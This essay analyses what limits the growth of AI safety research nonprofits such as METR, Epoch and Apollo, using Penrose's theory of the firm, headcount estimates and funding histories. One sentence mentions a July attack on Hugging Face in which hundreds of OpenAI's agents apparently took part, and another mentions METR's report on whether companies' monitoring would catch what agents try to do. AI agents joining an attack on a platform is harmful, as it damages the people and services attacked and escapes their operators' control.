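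A nonprofit's board can dismiss its director too, but board members don't lose money when the organisation is badly run. A funder can ask for a board seat, as in 2017, when the head of Open Philanthropy joined OpenAI's board as part of a $30 million grant. A funder without a seat can threaten to stop its funding, but carrying out the threat may shrink the whole organisation when only the director needed replacing.

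### Does management matter when the output is research?

Penrose's limit matters less if researchers do equally well under good and bad managers. McCormack, Propper and Smith (2013), in *Herding cats?*, tested whether this is true in British universities. In 2012, trained student interviewers telephoned the heads of 191 academic departments in business, computer science, English and psychology, and of 57 human resources departments, across 112 universities. They asked open questions and scored 17 management practices from 1 to 5, such as whether the department reviews each person's performance and how hard it tries to keep its best people. Two interviewers independently scored most of the calls, and the heads did not know in advance that they would be scored.

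The researchers then compared departments in the same type of university, allowing for differences in resources and past results. A department whose management score was one standard deviation higher ranked about 2.7 places higher in a national university guide and about 2.5 places higher for research. Its student satisfaction was 0.14 of a standard deviation higher, though this result is only weakly significant. These differences are modest. Departments in the most research-intensive universities ranked about 17 places above those in other old universities, about six times the difference associated with one standard deviation in management score.

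Departments that were good at attracting, promoting, rewarding and keeping strong staff did better, but those with high scores for setting targets and monitoring performance did not. A high score for the university's human resources department made no difference either. Well-managed and badly managed departments were often in the same university. The correlation between management scores within a university was only 0.09, compared with 0.53 for hospitals and 0.73 for manufacturers in earlier studies. If safety nonprofits are similar, strengthening the central office will do little for a badly run team.

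There are good reasons to doubt that management caused the better results. McCormack and colleagues claim only a correlation. The research ranking dates from 2008, four years before the interviews, so successful departments may have found it easier to attract and reward good people. The study measured rankings and did not measure how fast a department could have grown. McCormack and colleagues also mention a study of social care in which management mattered less for performance in nonprofits than in companies. The university evidence is therefore a fairly weak reason to think that business-style management helps researchers, mainly through decisions about whom to hire and keep.

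### Too few people to run things

Some people in AI safety think the field has neglected management. In 2026 two organisations that support AI safety work, Kairos and Constellation, announced the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 generalists. Generalists in this field aren't mainly researchers, but can run programmes, recruit, manage projects or build an organisation. The organisers argued that a shortage of generalists now limits the field more than a shortage of researchers does.

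They counted about seven fellowships for non-research work, with around 300 fellows a year, and more than 20 for research, with seven or eight times as many fellows. By their account, a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. A non-research vacancy may attract hundreds of applications, but only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements. They thought finance, law and similar jobs were different, because an experienced professional from outside could usually fill them.

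A separate investigation the same year, based on seven interviews and one written reply, found more mixed results. Most contributors worked in organisations that train people or study governance. Several had found open recruitment ineffective, but the leader of a small, established research organisation said operations were not among its main problems, because it had hired someone through a referral. One contributor worked at a six-year-old organisation with no written record of how it had made decisions, and had to learn its history from former staff. That case fits Penrose's theory, since much of what a manager needed to know existed only in other people's heads.

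An organiser in animal advocacy made a similar complaint in 2026, writing that management capacity was likely to become the movement's main limit as new funding arrived. Founders end up managing larger teams as their projects grow, and organisations promote strong staff without giving them time to manage. She estimated that managing one person well takes two to four hours a week. That is at or below the allowance in the earlier example, which was 0.1 of a lead's time for each established researcher, or four hours of a 40-hour week.

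AI safety nonprofits, animal advocacy groups and Coefficient Giving all seem to face the managerial limit that Penrose described in companies. Animal advocacy groups also live on donations, but most don't do research in an unsettled field. If they lack managers too, disagreement about research can't be the whole reason for the shortage at safety nonprofits. Coefficient Giving has plenty of money but says it lacks managers to train new grantmakers.

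The evidence comes mostly from people with a stake in the answer. Kairos and Constellation were advertising a programme to fill the gap. The two interviewers were trying to move into generalist jobs themselves and had considered setting up a fellowship, which they acknowledged as a source of bias. The animal advocacy organiser runs a community that supports people in the movement. This doesn't make them wrong, since people closest to a shortage often notice it first, but none of them compared vacancies, pay or time to hire with those of similar companies.

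If hundreds of people apply and five qualify, the shortage may come from overly strict requirements. The residency's organisers want applicants who share the mission and already know the field. Some interviewees thought a capable senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, and one organisation had hired such a person with great success. A reader who had run a small AI safety group doubted this could be done without a lot of individual mentoring. If the interviewees are right, nonprofits could relieve much of the shortage by recruiting more widely. Paying more could help too, since the animal advocacy organiser also blames low senior salaries. Even then, Penrose's argument implies that new managers would take up existing managers' time before they saved any.

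### Which assumptions fail

Companies without sales are a better test of the assumptions than the manufacturers Penrose studied. Where these companies have the same difficulty as the nonprofits, the theory needs adjusting for all young research organisations. Only the remaining differences come from being a nonprofit.

| Assumption | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation can sell shares to investors and offer them to staff | Fails outright | The nondistribution constraint forbids it |
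| Customers will eventually test the product | Fails outright for research given away free | For a start-up, the test is only delayed |
| Sales pay for growth | Fails in degree | Many companies also grow for years on outside money |
| Somebody can replace weak managers | Fails in degree | Boards can, but their members have no money at stake |
| Existing staff know the task well enough to teach it | Fails in degree | Evaluators mostly do, theorists often don't |
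| The organisation can train new leads | Fails in degree | It probably takes longer where results come slowly |
| Newcomers use up the time of existing staff | Holds | It doesn't depend on profit or on the type of work |
| Nobody can hire experience of working in this particular organisation | Holds | People gain it only by working there |

The verdicts on teaching the task and training leads are the least certain. A drug company's scientists may not know which molecule will work, but they usually agree on how to test it. Some safety research has no such agreed test, and a difference in degree that extreme can matter as much as if the theory failed outright. A theory group whose senior people can't agree on what counts as good work may be unable to train leads at all. It would then have the fixed limit on its size that Penrose thought firms could escape.

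Becoming a company can remove the two outright failures, and investors on the board could lose money if the managers were weak. But it doesn't make an unsettled task easier to teach or a lead quicker to train. After Elicit became a company, its new employees still had to learn the work from existing staff.

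## Which limits come earlier than in a firm, and which later?

A limit comes earlier in a nonprofit than in a firm if it becomes the binding limit at a smaller headcount. The firm here is a venture-backed company that also does hard technical work.

### Ten, 30 and 100 staff

At the earlier figure of $250,000 a person, ten staff cost $2.5 million a year, 30 cost $7.5 million and 100 cost $25 million.

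A company with ten staff usually lives on a seed round and is still finding out whether anyone wants its product. A nonprofit of that size doesn't have to show that customers want a product, but its budget is already too big for the smallest funders to cover. SFF's 2025 recommendation for Palisade, $1.13 million, would pay four or five people for a year. The nonprofit needs several grants of that size, or support from one of the few funders that give millions.

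It also has little spare time for supervision. If two of the ten are research leads, they can take on three or four hires a year at the earlier supervision rates. If one of them leaves, the other can't fully supervise the remaining eight, so hiring stops. A company that loses one of its two founders has a similar problem, but it can offer a replacement a large block of shares.

A company with 30 staff has probably raised a Series A and has most of its people working on one product, so any of the 435 pairs among them may need to talk. A nonprofit with five separate teams of six, whose leads talk to one another, has only 85 such pairs. Its five leads already supervise the other 25 researchers and have time for about six hires a year. The nonprofit can therefore grow by about 25% a year, if it has the money and can add leads at the same rate.

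With 100 staff, the nonprofit needs about 17 leads to keep one for every five other researchers. If it has to train them all itself and one trainee in three succeeds, it grows by 11% a year and takes more than 11 years to get from 30 people to 100. If it can hire enough leads from elsewhere to grow by 25% a year, it takes five to six years. Its director would also need help, because in the earlier example a director who has to read each team's research can oversee only six teams, or 36 people.

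The predictions for 100 staff rest on theory, because no AI safety research nonprofit seems to have been that large in 2025. The largest independent nonprofit counted in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) was the Centre for the Governance of AI, with about 40 people.

| Limit | Timing against the firm | Reason | Sign to look for | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research leads' time | Earlier, from about 10 staff | Leads are slow to train, and there are no shares to attract them | Unspent money and unfilled senior jobs | Fairly high |
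| Funders' attention | Earlier, mostly from 10 to 30 | Few funders, and no sales figures to show them | Long waits for a decision | Medium |
| Dependence on one funder | Earlier, from about 30 | Few funders can pay $7.5 million a year | Largest funder's share of income | Low |
| Delegation by targets | Earlier, from about 40 | Teams have costs but no profits | Director still reads every team's work | Medium |
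| Changing direction | Earlier, from about 10, in unsettled research | Staff join for an agenda as well as a job | Hiring stops while staff retrain | Low |
| Training newcomers | About the same | It takes existing staff's time anywhere | A slow year after a fast one | Medium |
| Security | About the same | It depends on whose secrets staff hold | Security staff among the first 40 | Medium |
| Communication overload | Later, from about 30, if projects are separate | Few pairs of people need to talk | Time spent in meetings | Medium |
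| Saturated demand | Later, mainly at 100 or more | Users pay nothing | Offers of free work declined | Medium |
| Exit forced by a weak product | Later, at every size | No customers to leave | Poor results but renewed grants | Fairly high |

### The disputable placements

Changing direction could count as either an earlier or a later limit. It stops a nonprofit's growth at a smaller size than a firm's because a researcher who joined for one agenda may lack the skills for another or not believe in it, while a software engineer can usually move to a new product without much retraining. But it is less likely to close a nonprofit than a firm. Lee and Kim found that start-ups which expanded within a year of founding were more likely to fail, so a wrong direction often ends a company, whereas MIRI and Redwood both survived theirs. Two nonprofits are thin evidence for this, and both did research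 with slow or unclear feedback.

Dependence on one funder may come earlier than in a firm. A nonprofit with 100 staff would use about 40% of everything SFF recommended in its 2026 main round, so it would almost certainly need Coefficient Giving. But a company with a single lead investor is also exposed, and dependence doesn't necessarily slow growth. Epoch grew on money that came almost entirely from one funder. Dependence does make a sudden contraction more likely, and headcounts from good years won't show that risk.

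Demand for free research is bound to look large, because the people who ask for it don't pay. A grant-funded nonprofit's equivalent of a saturated market is a funder who thinks its next project would achieve less than other uses of the money. Muehlhauser gave this as one reason why good organisations have funding gaps.

Demand for evaluation, at least, looks far from saturated. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. Six METR researchers received employee-level access at Anthropic in October. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that six people can't audit a leading AI company, and noted that big banks have large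 teams of examiners working inside them. If he is right, a single AI company could occupy a nonprofit of METR's size. None of this is evidence of demand for theoretical alignment research. Most start-ups with 30 people are also far from saturating their markets, so the difference between these nonprofits and firms should appear only at larger sizes.

Communication overload comes later than in a firm only where projects are separate, as in a theory group whose members each work on their own problem. METR's work is less separate, because its 2026 risk report on four AI companies had to combine evidence about what AI agents can do, what they try to do and whether the companies' monitoring would catch them. Staff working on that report had to talk to one another much as a product team does.

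The case that a limit comes later than in a firm is strongest for exit, but the evidence has a flaw. McAleese lists about 70 technical organisations and marks only three as closed, all in 2024. He searched for organisations in 2025, so he could easily have missed groups that had already failed quietly. One of the three, the Future of Humanity Institute, closed after years of administrative conflict with its host, Oxford University, which had frozen its hiring. A weak product played no part in the closure, and an independent start-up has no host that could freeze its hiring.

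### METR from scarce to plentiful money

METR's history shows how the order of the limits depends on how much money is available.

In October 2024 the Audacious Project, through which donors jointly fund large projects, raised about $38 million for a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*. METR describes this as its first institutional-scale funding. Over three years, $17 million would pay for about 19 researchers at $300,000 a year each, or 11 at $500,000. A rise in pay at AI companies can therefore reduce the number of researchers a nonprofit can employ, even if its grants haven't changed.

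A year later METR was looking for money again. In its *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November, it asked for about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026. The appeal in which METR said that fundraising partly limited its recruiting seems to date from about then. METR still hired Tom Cunningham, a senior economist who had been a data scientist at OpenAI. But more money would probably have let it make more or better offers, so money was at least close to the binding limit.

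METR then raised about $71 million in commitments in just six months, which it announced on 14 August 2026 (METR, *Updates*). That is nearly five times the $15 million it had asked for, although donors may have spread their commitments over several years. METR lists foundations, pooled funds, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK government's AI Security Institute among the donors.

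By that summer METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, was describing a different limit. She told Business Insider that ideally she would make the team many times larger and that METR could raise the money it needed, but that a shortage of talent held it back. Her remarks appear in Chinese in 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026; roughly, "Even $500,000 a year can't fill the jobs"). METR had about 35 staff and, as Business Standard notes, was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. At a hypothetical average cost of $500,000 a person, 35 staff cost $17.5 million a year, and $71 million would pay for twice as many people for two years, so METR could have afforded to double at once.

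METR grew much more slowly than that. McAleese estimated that it had 31 staff in September 2025. A New York Times article, reprinted in The Indian Express as *How do you measure an AI boom?*, called it a 30-person nonprofit in April 2026, and Business Insider counted 35 staff in late July. Taken literally, these figures mean growth of about 13% in ten months. But McAleese's figure is an outsider's estimate and the April figure is probably rounded, so miscounting a few people could halve or double the rate.

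METR wrote in early 2026 that it was investing heavily in recruitment. Its *Progress Report* (2026) records that between March and June METR hired researchers from leading PhD programmes, moved some of its best contractors into full-time jobs, and took on a nonprofit founder and an experienced chief operating officer. METR credited both the candidates' interest and its donors' support. The operations hires may also help with the shortage of leads. In 2024 Barnes handed the job of executive director to Emma Abele in order to head research, but by 2026 Barnes was chief executive again. An experienced operations chief can free some of her time for research, though by Penrose's argument only after learning how METR works.

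### Is the limit talent or its price?

Barnes's statement leaves open what would happen if METR paid more. Anthropic's registration filing gives an idea of the pay METR competes with. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports personnel expenses of $3.152 billion for the first half of 2026. That is about $1.2 million a year for each of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed at the end of September. The true average is probably higher, because Anthropic had fewer employees in the first half. The figure presumably includes shares, taxes and benefits as well as salaries, so it isn't directly comparable with an advertised salary.

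METR says its base salaries are competitive with those of the top AI companies, and its president, Chris Painter, says pay is similar except that METR can't offer shares. If METR spent $1.2 million on each of its 35 people, it would need $42 million a year, and $71 million would last about 20 months. So an apparent shortage of talent at $503,000 a person might be a shortage of money at twice that. But existing staff might resent such a gap in pay, and a higher offer might attract people who come mainly for the money.

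Some recent hires suggest that pay isn't the main obstacle. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced in September that he would join METR. He cited incidents such as the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part, and said outsiders needed to be able to see what happens inside AI companies. Josh Engels announced on 12 September that he had left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR three weeks earlier, and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI (The Indian Express, *'We need more time'*, 2026). He wrote that he enjoyed his old job but moved because he thought the stakes were so high.

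Both moves came after the July attack and after METR had raised most of its new money, so we can't separate the effects of the two. Both men already worked on safety, so METR's gain was partly a loss to the companies' own safety teams. A researcher on METR's best-known project moved in the other direction the same year, to OpenAI. Still, experienced safety researchers need much less time than junior recruits before they can supervise others. If incidents at AI companies bring more of them to nonprofits, the shortage of leads could ease without any change in pay or training. Painter expects clear regulation to have a similar effect.

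Growth has also brought METR problems that take time from research. METR (2026) described two security incidents. In March, attackers found a researcher's personal server, which had accidentally lost its password protection, and stole a key to publicly available AI models. Over three weeks they used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the AI company had given METR for free. METR missed the theft at first because its own evaluations often use huge volumes of text and produce strange errors. In May, another group of attackers probed its public systems, and METR shut down nearly all its public services and internal access to sensitive data while it investigated.

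METR then hired a security lead and planned to hire a full-time security engineer, two jobs in an organisation of about 35 that don't directly produce research. METR also keeps AI companies' secrets behind information barriers, so a lead without access can't fully supervise someone who has it. A commercial security firm of the same size would need much the same precautions, so security is in the middle of the table.

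METR was therefore limited first by money and then by people in late 2025, but by August 2026 the order had reversed. An extra $5 million would probably have sped up its hiring in late 2025 but made little difference by August 2026. If AI share prices fell and donors gave less, the order could reverse again. A new group with five people and no reputation may be limited first by funders' attention whether money is scarce or plentiful, because it can't use money that Coefficient Giving doesn't have time to grant.

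### Larger organisations or more of them?

McAleese estimated that organisations working on AI safety had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from about 400 in an estimate he made in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 did other work, such as policy. In the growth curves he fitted for technical organisations, the number of organisations rose by 24% a year and the number of workers by 21%.

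McAleese's data can't show that the average organisation shrank slightly each year and that all the growth came from new ones, though those rates imply it. His table has one staff figure for each organisation and the year it started, so his yearly totals seem to give every organisation its 2025 headcount from the beginning. Growth inside an organisation would then not appear in the totals, and the gap between 24% and 21% would mean only that newer organisations tend to be smaller than older ones.

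A better test is to compare his two estimates of technical workers, which were about 300 in 2022 and 604 in 2025. Most of the growth came from new organisations. In his table, those that started in 2023 or later add up to 243 workers, which is 40% of the 2025 total and about 80% of the increase. They include METR, which began inside the Alignment Research Center in 2022. If METR counts as an older organisation, the new ones' share of the increase falls to about 70%.

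This may overstate the share of new organisations. McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated their staff from their websites. He listed ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a commenter from the center said it had about 18. He listed only 40 at Anthropic, under interpretability, so he may have missed much of the growth in AI companies' safety teams. However, his 2022 estimate came from a less complete list. If it missed people at organisations that already existed, those organisations grew less than the comparison suggests, and the share of new ones was larger.

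Growth through new organisations is also normal among companies. John Haltiwanger and colleagues found in 2013 that start-ups account for a large share of American job creation and that, after accounting for age, small companies don't systematically grow faster than large ones. So the same pattern among nonprofits doesn't prove that they stop growing sooner than firms.

More than half of the technical organisations in McAleese's table had five people or fewer, and the average was about nine. One research lead can run a team of roughly five. The field seems to grow by adding single-team organisations. That suits researchers who disagree about direction, but each organisation needs its own fundraising, accounts and grant investigation. Five such organisations use more of grantmakers' time than one organisation with five teams would.

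### Testing the order on headcounts

The table below compares several nonprofits with a government institute and two companies. All the September 2025 figures are McAleese's estimates. He splits some organisations between his technical and non-technical lists, and the table adds those figures together.

| Organisation | Main source of money | Started | Headcount | People added a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
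| METR | Donations | 2022 | 31 in September 2025, about 35 in July 2026 | About 10, then about 5 |
| Epoch AI | Grants, nearly all from one funder | 2022 | 25 in September 2025 | About 8 |
| Apollo Research | Grants | 2023 | 19 in September 2025 | About 10 |
| Redwood Research | Grants | 2021 | 10 in October 2021, 10 in September 2025 | None since 2021 |
| MIRI | Donations | 2000 | About 20 researchers in early 2020, 5 people in September 2025 | Shrinking |
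| UK AI Security Institute | Government | 2023 | 75 in September 2025 | About 38 |
| Goodfire | Investors | 2024 | 29 in September 2025 | About 29 |
| Anthropic | Customers and investors | 2021 | About 5,300 in September 2026 | About 1,000 |

The annual figures are rough because McAleese gives only the year each organisation started. MIRI's two counts also cover different work, since the first is of its research team and the second is of the advocacy staff on McAleese's list.

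Redwood and MIRI fit the idea that a change of direction can hold back a small research nonprofit. Redwood was no larger in 2025 than four years earlier, although it had raised more than $20 million in that time. Goodfire's rapid start fits the idea that shares help an organization grow. Transluce, a nonprofit that also studies the inside of AI models and also started in 2024, had 15 people, while Goodfire had 29. But one pair is weak evidence, and Gray Swan AI, a company of the same age, is listed with only three people.

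METR, Epoch and Apollo each added eight to ten people a year up to 2025, although they had different funders. A shared shortage of research leads could explain this similar growth, but so could chance or funders giving young organisations similar amounts.

Epoch doesn't fit two of the table's placements. It had 25 people three years after its founding while depending on a single funder, and it secured far larger grants after a co-founder left with two colleagues. METR doesn't fit the placement of dependence on one funder either, but for a different reason. It raised $71 million from many sources, although according to the table an organization of its size should depend heavily on one. In late 2025 METR also reported that fundraising was holding back recruitment, so a shortage of research leads wasn't its only early limit.

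The UK AI Security Institute is a more serious problem for the claim that research leads are the earliest limit. Two years after it started, it had about 75 people, though it could not offer shares or match AI companies' pay. A government can promise a steadier budget than most donors can, and a public institute has authority with AI companies that a new nonprofit lacks. Much of the institute's work is also testing AI systems, where feedback is relatively quick. If a nonprofit could get the same advantages, a shortage of leads might limit its growth much later than the table suggests. But the institute may have hired some people who would otherwise have led teams at nonprofits, in which case it grew partly by leaving nonprofits with fewer leads.

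Anthropic is the strongest evidence against treating any of the growth rates in these examples as fixed. If it began with about a dozen people, its headcount has nearly tripled every year on average for more than five years. Its newcomers also had to learn from existing staff, but it could attract experienced managers with salaries and shares, and its rising sales gave investors a reason to keep funding its growth. A research nonprofit that can grow only 25% because its leads have limited time might grow faster if it could make the same offers. If so, nonprofits are short of leads partly because two of the theories' assumptions fail completely for them, that an organisation can sell shares and that customers will test its product.
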